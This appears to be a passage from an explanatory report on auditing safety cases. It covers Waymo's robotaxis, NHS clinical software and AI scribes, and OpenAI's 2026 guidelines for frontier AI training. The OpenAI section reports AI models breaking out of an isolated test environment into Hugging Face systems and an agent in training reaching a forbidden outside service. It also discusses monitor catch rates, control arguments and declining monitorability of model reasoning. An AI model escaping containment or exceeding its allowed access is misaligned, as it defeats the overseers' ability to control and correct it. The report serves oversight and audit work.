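This is correct only if the agent is no more likely to make a mistake when the software is unsure. That is doubtful, because low sun or a parked lorry that hides the lights from the car's cameras may also hide them from the agent. If the agent is wrong in one of every 20 of these harder cases, the figure rises to one in 1,000. An auditor could measure the agents' error rate by showing them recordings of hard cases for which the right answer is known. A site visit of a few days would probably not reveal it, since agents may see few such cases in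 that time.

### After the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its inquiry with a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will look for the causes of these incidents and has not yet concluded that the fix was inadequate.

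Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether "most" means 11 of 20 or 90 of 100. The two periods also differ in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period after the fix had lasted almost a year, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped considerably.

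Waymo responded that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging if it is correct, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The number of citations also depends on whether violations are recorded. Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, people had to see the violations as they happened.

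More faults appeared within weeks. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of November because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Police signals, closed lanes and school buses all require a driver to follow an unusual instruction that overrides the normal rules of the road. It is unknown whether the faults have a common cause, but an auditor would now want Waymo's list of hazards to include all instructions of this kind.

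### Could the audit have been right?

The school bus failures don't contradict the audit, because TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo creates and manages claims, and ISO 15026-2 sets no requirements for the quality of a safety case's contents. Suppose the safety case claimed that the cars stay stopped for school buses. A named employee could have written that claim, attached test results and had it reviewed according to policy. The August release would have made the claim false without changing any of those records.

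The table compares the two kinds of evidence for four claims that a robotaxi operator might make.

| Claim | Process evidence | Behavioural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stay stopped for active school buses | A reviewed claim with test results attached | Illegal passes per 1,000 buses met, on the current release |
| Remote agents answer correctly | Training records and a site visit | Share of wrong answers on recordings with known answers |
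| A new release is at least as safe as the last | A signed release review | Both releases run on the same recorded situations |
| The company corrects faults quickly | A policy with deadlines | Time from the first known failure to the fix |

The last claim, which Favarò and colleagues make, is that monitoring lets Waymo act quickly on safety issues after deployment. The recall report already has evidence on this. Waymo took 38 days from the first known failure to decide on a fix and another 18 days to finish installing it. Waymo's own monitoring recorded that first failure, which counts in its favour, but without a limit set in advance, nobody can say whether 56 days is quick.

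The failures do have some bearing on the process, though. Waymo reviews each release before deploying it, and the August release passed. Either the review included no test that could reveal the new behaviour around school buses, or it included one that missed it. Both are weaknesses in coverage, which Waymo's credibility assessment is supposed to examine. A process audit could have found such a gap if the auditors had picked a recent release, asked what had changed, and traced which tests would have caught a harmful side effect.

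Koopman asks why Waymo hadn't noticed or acted if its cars had always passed school buses. If the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, he argues, the millions of miles on earlier software did not predict it. The recall report supports the second possibility, at least for the fault it describes. Although the software's behaviour around school buses changed, most of its behaviour probably carries over from one release to the next, so the earlier miles still have some value as evidence.

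### Better than human drivers?

Waymo claims to be better than human drivers around school buses, which is a much narrower claim than the one it makes about pedestrian injuries. Koopman disputes the school bus claim. By his rough calculation, Waymo's record of school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The statements quoted here don't include the figures behind either comparison, so an auditor could not accept either one as it stands.

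Waymo's cars and human drivers should be compared by the number of illegal passes divided by the number of times a driver met a stopped bus with active signals. In the incident on 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus, so human drivers break this law too. But the incident doesn't provide a rate for either group, because the NTSB's account doesn't count the drivers who waited, and one Waymo car can't establish a rate for the fleet.

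Waymo could calculate its side of the comparison with human drivers from its own logs. A checkable claim might be that the current release illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 active school buses. By the 3/n rule, supporting that claim would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure, ideally spread over many cities, streets and types of bus. The rate for human drivers is harder to measure because bus cameras record the drivers who pass, but someone would have to go through the footage to count those who stopped.

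The two sides also disagree about the acceptance criterion. One commenter on Koopman's article asked whether a worse record in a few rare situations is acceptable if self-driving cars prevent many deaths overall, and noted that most people commit traffic violations every day. Waymo might well pass a criterion based on total harm. But Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence, and that nobody should have to wait for a child to die before acting. A good average also doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place. Waymo could have kept its service running and avoided the areas around schools for two short periods a day, as Austin had asked, with little effect on the lives its cars may save elsewhere.

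### California's rules

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, summarises the rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Cars and other light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase, and heavy vehicles 500,000. The company must also prepare a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations.

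The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies must submit a comprehensive description of the safety case, including how the evidence supports it, rather than all the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. The department also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, since companies keep revising the case for as long as the system is in use. Because no single standard covers automated driving, each company states which standards and methods it applied.

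A reviewer with only the description, whether a department employee or an outside expert, could find a missing hazard, a vague criterion or a weak inference, but would need the underlying data to check that a test result is correct. The department can ask for specific information about incidents on public roads after it grants a permit, but by then the cars are in traffic.

The mileage requirement is easy to verify and proves little about rare failures. If a company drove all 50,000 miles in a phase without a single failure of some kind, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of

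3/50,000 = 0.00006 failures per mile

or about one in 16,700 miles. Many Americans drive nearly that far in a year. In late 2025 Waymo's whole fleet covered 50,000 miles about every four hours.

Such a test could easily have missed the school bus fault. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in the roughly eight weeks that the faulty software was in wide use, and it received twelve citations, or one per 1.3 million miles. If failures occurred at that rate and were spread evenly, a test of 50,000 miles would have had less than a 4% chance of including one. Citations undercount the failures, but even with ten times as many, the chance would have been only about 31%. A company could do much better by driving its test cars along school bus routes when the buses are running.

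The requirement screens out frequent faults. A car that made a dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles would almost certainly do so at least once in 50,000. For rarer failures, California relies more on oversight after the permit is granted. Companies must report system failures, hard braking, collisions and miles driven. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation, which gives the department a record that the company did not produce. The department can also restrict a fleet's size, speed, locations or operating weather when public safety requires it. In California, a request like Austin's would therefore not need the company's consent, because the department could order the cars to stay away from certain places.

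## Clinical safety cases in England's National Health Service

Standards in England's National Health Service (NHS) call for two safety cases for every digital tool used in care, one from the maker and one from the organisation that uses the tool. No regulator collects these safety cases, whereas California asks a robotaxi company to describe its safety case to a regulator before it can run a commercial service. In a 2025 survey, most NHS tools had neither safety case on record.

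### Two standards, two safety cases

The standard for makers is DCB0129, and the one for hospitals and other organisations that deploy a tool is DCB0160. Both require three things that matter to an auditor:

- **A hazard log.** This lists the ways the tool could harm a patient, how severe and how likely each is, and what controls it.
- **A clinical safety case report.** This summarises the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.
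- **A clinical safety officer.** This is a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor or nurse, who reviews the risks and signs off the tool.

The maker can give every customer the same safety case, but each customer also has to write its own because staff, patients and computer systems differ between customers. For example, a warning sent to the ward pharmacist controls a hazard only in hospitals where a pharmacist is on duty to read it.

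According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions of the standards date from 2018, and health bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" them. NHS England, which runs the service, nonetheless describes them as mandatory. Since 2018, Parliament has created a duty to comply with such standards and made it possible to extend that duty to suppliers. NHS England will probably use these powers for the revised versions.

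Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reports that the revision began in December 2024, partly because of AI. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) argues that the standards suit software with fixed logic, which behaves consistently under test. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026. The NHS England questionnaire asks whether guidance should cover AI, but only in a part about guidance and support. It says that changes to the requirements will probably come from answers to a different part, so new provisions for AI could end up as guidance rather than requirements.

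### How many tools have a safety case?

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests in early 2025 to 239 NHS organisations: England's hospital, mental health and ambulance trusts, and the boards that plan local care. They asked how many digital tools each organisation used and how many of those tools had each type of safety case. Of the 204 organisations that replied, 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments. A product used at ten trusts counts as ten deployments, since each trust needs its own DCB0160 safety case.

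| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Maker's only | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations did not answer every question. For the same reason, the paper's estimate that over 10,000 deployments have no documented assurance is partly an extrapolation. Organisations directly reported 5,982 such deployments out of 8,536. They also differed in what they counted, with one trust reporting three tools and another 1,115. The survey did not separate AI from other software and left out general practitioners (GPs).

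Checking that a safety case report exists is about the easiest test an auditor could apply, and most of these deployments would fail it. One organisation explained that the maker's safety case is "not requested as part of the IT procurement process". Compliance is possible, though, since 13 organisations, including a trust with 50 tools, reported having both safety cases for every tool.

Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reports. They warn that some organisations barely alter a template or adopt another organisation's safety case without adapting it. The standards do not define what a good safety case is or provide for anyone to audit its quality.

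### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, and often a letter. About 40% of British GPs say they have used one, according to the Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counts 27 scribes in use in England.

NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, which began in January 2026 with 19 self-certified companies, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). NHS England checks only that a supplier's submission is complete, so a hospital that relies on the registry has to examine the supplier's evidence itself.

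The two safety cases became more important on 29 July 2026, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on scribes. HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026) quotes the guidance's main point, that the agency does not regulate a scribe as a medical device if its maker intends it solely for transcribing, summarising, drafting letters or suggesting codes for a clinician to review. NHS England had advised that a scribe that summarises would probably count as a device. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that two similar products could now fall under different rules because of how their makers market them.

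The table sketches part of a hospital's hazard log for an AI scribe. Most of the hazards and controls follow NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, and the last column lists what an auditor could check.

| Hazard | Example | Control | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note leaves something out | A prawn allergy becomes "nil known" | The clinician reviews the draft | Share of planted omissions that clinicians notice |
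| The note includes something invented | An instruction to continue Prozac, which nobody had discussed | The clinician reviews the draft | Share of planted inventions that clinicians notice |
| The note reverses a finding | "Null demyelination" loses the word "null" | The clinician compares the draft with the test result | Signed notes against the original results |
| The note enters the wrong record | A clinician pastes it into another patient's file | A direct link to the record system | Test transfers and incident reports |
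| The scribe works worse for some patients | It misunderstands a regional accent | A trial with such patients before wider use | Error rates for each group |
| The scribe exceeds its purpose | It suggests a diagnosis | Limits built in by the supplier | Attempts to get past those limits |

The Prozac and demyelination errors are real cases, which Stanciuc reports from a warning by Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog. In the demyelination case, the patient was told they had nerve damage when the test had found none. The prawn allergy example comes from simulated medication histories in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*.

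### How often scribes make mistakes

In that simulation, a scribe that used both video and sound got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or about 2%, when compared with a human-written reference. A scribe can look safer when its error rate is given per data point rather than per note. If each history contained 20 data points and errors were independent, about a third of histories would contain at least one error.

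*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on real consultations at a Californian health system. Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe and checked 356 of its drafts. They found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly told a patient to start taking aspirin.

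The 95% interval for the rate of serious errors is about 3% to 8%, or wider if some doctors judged more strictly than others. The true rate may be higher because each doctor reviewed drafts of their own consultations and could report only the errors they noticed. The errors they missed are the most likely to reach a patient's record. The study also did not compare the drafts with notes that doctors wrote themselves, which contain mistakes too.

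These measurements cover particular products, and the 2024 scribe is now old. But *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 comparison of six scribes for primary care, also found omissions in all six.

### What is left to the clinician

NHS England tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve every output. The safety case for a scribe therefore depends on how often drafts contain a serious error and how often the clinician misses it. Suppose 5.3% of drafts contain one and clinicians miss one in ten. The share of signed notes with a serious error is then

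0.053 × 0.1 = 0.0053

or about one in 190. If clinicians miss only one in a hundred, it falls to about one in 1,900. The quality of the review matters as much as the quality of the scribe, but Taylor and colleagues did not measure how many errors remained after it.

They did obtain the supplier's editing records for 960 notes, and doctors had left 14.9% of these unchanged. In the quality check, 68% of drafts had no reported fault, so the unchanged notes don't show that the doctors were careless. An edit also doesn't show that a doctor read the whole note, because someone who corrects the first line may skip the rest.

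Clinicians' reviews of AI output sometimes fail. Fortune (2025) reported that a false diagnosis from an AI tool entered an NHS patient's record even though a clinician was supposed to check the output first. Biased predictions also misled clinicians in the American diagnosis experiment described earlier.

Clinicians can't detect some errors in an AI scribe's notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and another carried 12. Ten of the 20 mistakes were in translating the patient's words, and the first scribe repeated eight of these while the second repeated all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language heard the same wrong translation, so the note looks correct to them.

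An auditor could measure how well clinicians review draft notes by planting errors in drafts from simulated consultations, much like the earlier test of recruiters. For real consultations, the auditor needs the recording, because a note with an omission can look complete. NHS England advises buyers to ask how long a supplier keeps the audio and transcripts. Deleting them early protects patients' privacy but makes past omissions much harder to find. NHS England also tells organisations to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the maker, which at least gives an auditor a second set of figures.

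### From a hazard to a model test

NHS England accepts that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, fills part of the gap. According to *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160*, by the consultancy 8fold Governance, the NHS has pointed to AMLAS as a reference. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages. It uses cancer screening as an example for the first two, and the table extends the example to the rest.

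| Stage | What the team does | Cancer screening from X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which safety requirements depend on the model, and describes where it will work | Lists the X-ray machines, and states whether a clinician also checks the result |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements for the model | Limits the rates of missed cancers and false alarms |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Gathers images from every listed machine, with confirmed diagnoses |
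| 4. Learning | Trains and tests candidate models | Compares how many cancers each model misses |
| 5. Verification | Checks the chosen model against the requirements | Tests it on images kept out of training |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model and tests it within the system | Runs it in the clinic's own software |

A failed check can send the team back to an earlier stage, for example to collect more images from one machine. Each stage also produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and counts 34 items of evidence in total. An auditor can trace any test result back to the hazard it is meant to control.

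AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole system has to support. If the hospital overlooks a hazard, a model can pass every stage of AMLAS and still be dangerous. The method is also mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. A company that builds a scribe on another company's language model did not choose the training data and may know little about it.

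Habli and colleagues place AMLAS within the larger BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. Its top level is an ethical argument that the benefits and risks fall fairly on the people affected. The level below is an argument about the whole system, supported by arguments about the system's models. AMLAS provides the argument for a model with a specific purpose, while a general-purpose model needs a separate argument.

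For a scribe, the ethical argument would have to address patients whose accents often lead to transcription errors, since they bear more of the risk. The system argument would cover the clinician's review and the link to the record. The argument about the language model is the hardest to make. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that patterns for such arguments are at an early stage and have not yet had independent scrutiny.

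### The AI Clinician

An early medical application of AMLAS concerned the AI Clinician, a research system that recommended treatment for sepsis. It was a proof of concept, and its developers did not intend it for use on patients as it stood. It learned from intensive care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often clinicians had made them. (The sepsis example about sudden dose changes, described earlier, comes from a different study.)

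| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

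Across all 984,269 data points, the study reports 21,489 hazardous decisions by clinicians and 20,079 by the original model. After the researchers retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, the number fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians. The model's performance, which the researchers could only estimate from past records, fell from 99.5 to 90 on a scale where the clinicians scored about 0.

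An auditor would question the reported total, because the clinicians' counts for the four decisions add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more. The situations overlap, which could explain a difference, but a difference of exactly 1,000 looks more like a mistake. With the higher total, the reduction would be about 16%.

The overall rates, 2.2% for clinicians and 1.9% for the retrained model, include many data points at which none of these hazards could arise. In the risky situations alone, the rates are about 14% and 12%. These figures come from the training data, so they do not show how the model would behave with new patients. Some decisions that the study counts as hazardous may have been right, since clinicians sometimes deliberately raise blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage.

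Retraining removed only about 6% of the original model's hazardous decisions. A software rule blocking all four types would have been much easier to verify, but would also have blocked the justified exceptions. Festor and colleagues did not cover AMLAS's data and deployment stages, and acknowledged that a finished system would have to address many more hazards.

### What a signature adds

In the NHS, the clinical safety officer has to judge whether the list of hazards is long enough and the remaining risk acceptable. An auditor can easily confirm from records who signed the safety case, which version they signed, when they signed it and what training they had. The signature is useful because someone has to read the safety case before signing it, and investigators know whom to ask after an accident. It does not settle who pays for any harm, and NHS England warns that liability may fall on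 the trust if nobody else accepts it.

The quality of the officer's judgement is much harder to check. Oskrochi and colleagues report that officers typically receive only 9 to 12 hours of training before they qualify, much of it online. A certificate of attendance is weak evidence of the qualities they say a good officer needs, which are an understanding of the technology, enough clinical experience, and the confidence to challenge senior managers.

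The maker also appoints its own clinical safety officer. *Logging the hazard* (Healthcare Today, 2026), for example, is by a GP who is both clinical safety officer and a clinical director at Heidi, which makes a scribe. The standard allows this, and an insider knows the product well, but someone in a senior role also has an interest in the product's success. *Logging the hazard* argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. That may be right, but this safeguard relies even more on the clinician's review, so someone outside the company should test whether the training works.

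An auditor could test part of an officer's judgement by asking a second officer to list the hazards without seeing the first list. Suppose the first finds 20 hazards, the second finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists. If the two worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the estimated total is

20 × 18 / 15 = 24

Together they found 23, which suggests that they missed about one. They probably missed more, because two officers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. The auditor could also compare the hazard log with later incidents, and look for cases where the officer delayed or refused a release. NHS England's consultation asks what minimum qualifications officers should have, but not specifically whether anyone should review a sample of their decisions.

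## OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before they start or continue training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A colleague would then look for flaws in the safety case and write a report. A safety case for a frontier model is harder to write than one for an AI scribe, because nobody can list everything the model might do or every use people will find for it.

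### From a 2024 proposal to company policy

Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI in March 2024. They were concerned with catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and they sorted the arguments a developer could make into four types:

- **Inability.** The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control.** The model might be capable of it, but the safeguards around it would stop it.
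- **Trustworthiness.** The model could get past the safeguards, but it behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference.** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

As their models improve, developers have to move down this list to arguments that are harder to audit. An auditor can test inability by giving the model dangerous tasks, with good tools and plenty of attempts, and seeing whether it fails. An auditor can also test control by having people or other models try to defeat the safeguards. Tests give much weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because a model that behaves well in them may behave differently elsewhere. Deference has the same problem, because the auditor must then establish that the adviser is trustworthy.

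In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al.) advised companies to set up ways of producing and reviewing safety cases, and suggested that governments consider using the cases to assess compliance with future regulation. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic that year, and *Safety Cases*, by its researchers Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, set out the open questions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the institute's later templates built directly on the inability and control arguments.

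Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies. In its policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, relied on a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, to recommend safeguards. The company's leaders could approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

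### The September guidelines

OpenAI published the guidelines on 28 September 2026, two months after its models broke out of an isolated test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run continues, but describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is a challenge, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

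卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in detail. The safety case has to cover containment, monitoring and alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as intended. Another team member then writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

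The table sorts the main guidelines by what an auditor could do with each.

| Guideline | Confirm from records | Measure | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written case before the run | Its date, against the date the run started or resumed | How many of its test results others can repeat | Whether the argument is sound |
| Alignment training | That staff reviewed the training data | Share of planted flaws in training tasks that the review catches | Whether the model learned what its developers intended |
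| Containment | Red-team reports, and when staff fixed each weakness | Share of simulated escapes that fail | Whether a stronger model would try something else |
| Monitoring | Alerts and responses | Share of known failures that the monitors catch | Whether they cover unknown failures |
| Dissenting report | That it exists and the team answered it | Share of planted flaws that dissenters find | Whether the answers are good enough |
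| Veto | That each reviewer saw the case and could refuse | How often reviewers refuse | Whether they would refuse under pressure |
| Automatic pause | That a pause happened, and when | Delay before a pause in a drill | Whether the right alerts can trigger it |
| Access for auditors | What they asked for and received | Share of requests granted | Whether they saw enough to reach a conclusion |

The records in the second column are useful only if nobody can rewrite them. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, evaluation and internal use, so an auditor could compare the safety case with the original records.

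### How often monitors catch failures

Monitoring is the easiest of the three safeguards to measure. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests of the company's monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. If the monitors caught 114 of 120 known failures, their detection rate would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to 98%.

An auditor would first ask whether the engineers had tuned the monitors on the same 120 failures, which would inflate the catch rate. The rate also depends on the model. Some monitoring relies on a model's written reasoning, and a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by three former OpenAI employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a drop in how well people can monitor the reasoning of models in the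 class of Astra, OpenAI's flagship. A catch rate measured on an older model's incidents may therefore be too high for its successor.

OpenAI wants monitors that miss very little, and such monitors usually raise many false alarms. Suppose agents run a million sessions in a week and 100 involve real misbehaviour. Monitors that catch 95 of these and wrongly flag 0.5% of the other sessions produce about 5,100 alerts, of which one in 54 is real. Limiting the deadline to high-priority alerts should make the load more manageable, but staff who see mostly false alarms may still acknowledge alerts without much thought.

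An auditor has to sample sessions that raised no alert to find failures the monitors miss, and OpenAI does audit its current internal traffic. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong. By the 3/n rule, fewer than 0.1% of unflagged sessions contain a failure that the reviewers would recognise. But with nearly a million sessions, that could still mean almost 1,000 missed failures. The 95 failures that the monitors caught could then be as few as 9% of the total, even though they make up 95% of the recorded incidents.

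The auditor would have to read several hundred thousand sessions to rule this out. A language model could do the reading, but someone would then need to measure how many failures it misses. A larger sample also does little to reveal a hidden objective that never shows in the logs.

### When a run has to stop

Computing records are clear evidence of a pause because they show when a run stopped and restarted, but it is harder to determine whether the run should have stopped earlier.

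An incident on 20 September, shortly before OpenAI published the guidelines, shows why the wording of the trigger matters. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent in training reached an outside service it should not have been able to contact. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that.

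If starting a review counts as acknowledging an alert, the automatic pause would not have applied, because someone responded almost immediately. An auditor should therefore measure the time until the work stops as well as the time until someone responds. OpenAI now stops work automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, which addresses this type of incident. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

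OpenAI's older framework instead used a model's capabilities as the trigger. If a model under development reached a "Critical" level of capability, the company had to have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. After the July incident, experts said the models may have crossed into a category in which OpenAI's policies required a temporary pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*. Someone has to judge whether a model has reached such a level, and the developer's own staff may be reluctant to conclude that it has. A missed deadline can be identified without that judgement, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model is.

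A third trigger in the guidelines also depends on judgement. OpenAI wants a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. An auditor could go through the past year's list of security flaws and ask which safety cases relied on each broken safeguard and what happened to those runs.

### Dissent and vetoes

An auditor can easily confirm that a dissenting report exists, but it is harder to tell whether the report made any difference. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the July incident. The emails recorded their dissent but changed nothing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release its models on time.

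The new guidelines at least require the training team to reply to objections. An auditor could list every objection from the past year and check whether each got a reply and whether it changed the run. If no objection delayed or altered a run, the auditor would want to know why. It would also help to give dissenters an old safety case with known flaws and count how many they find.

All of this depends on people not being afraid to write what they think. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's oversight committees a week after the company fired them. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, and Korbak had co-written the UK institute's paper on safety cases. They wrote that they had been able to disagree openly at OpenAI, but that the firings, and the way the company communicated them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and they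 acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. Still, an auditor would struggle to tell from a report alone whether its writers had held back, and so would need to interview staff in confidence.

Each reviewer can now veto a run. This is stricter than the 2025 arrangement, which let leaders reject the advisory group's recommendation. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI and read the same document, so they may all miss the same gap. OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). An auditor could read those reviews and check whether leaders who delayed a run for safety reasons were rated lower than those who finished on time.

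Auditors need access for most of these checks. In November, OpenAI began a pilot with four outside organisations, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of the four, Apollo Research, has since complained that OpenAI limited its assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

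### After training

The September guidelines concern training, but a model in use also needs a safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the later stages. A model moves from research to internal deployment, where employees use it for real work, and then to external deployment, where customers use it. A safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards before each move.

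During research, OpenAI depends mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not believe that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. This is a control argument in the terms of the 2024 proposal. Once employees use the model outside containment, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on alignment from then on. The safety case therefore relies more on the model's trustworthiness, which is harder to verify, when the model has more ways to do damage.

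OpenAI's evidence at this point includes replays of past programming sessions, which show how the new model would have behaved. An auditor with the recordings could repeat this test. But the test covers only the kinds of work people gave earlier models, and employees will probably give a more capable model harder and longer tasks.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use. An auditor could confirm from the records that the evaluation came before employees gained access. To decide whether the model passed, the auditor would also need an acceptance criterion that OpenAI had set before seeing the results.

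For external deployment, OpenAI adds more tests, publishes the results in a "system card", and has outsiders test its most capable models. It also reviews the alerts from internal use, which are valuable because they come from real work and could show whether the tests had predicted the model's behaviour. For example, if the replays suggested one serious violation in 10,000 sessions but internal monitoring found one in 500, an auditor should give the replays little weight in the next safety case.

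After release, OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards even when they cause no harm. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. An auditor who could see the full internal list of incidents could count how many OpenAI published and read its reasons for withholding the rest.

### Do these count as safety cases?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that safety cases for frontier AI take their name from older industries but use little of those industries' method. One of the colleagues, Habli, also led the work on the BIG argument, so the critics favour a rival approach. Their objection is still serious. The 2024 proposals recommended safety cases partly because of their record in those industries, and if developers leave out the methods used there, that record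 is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

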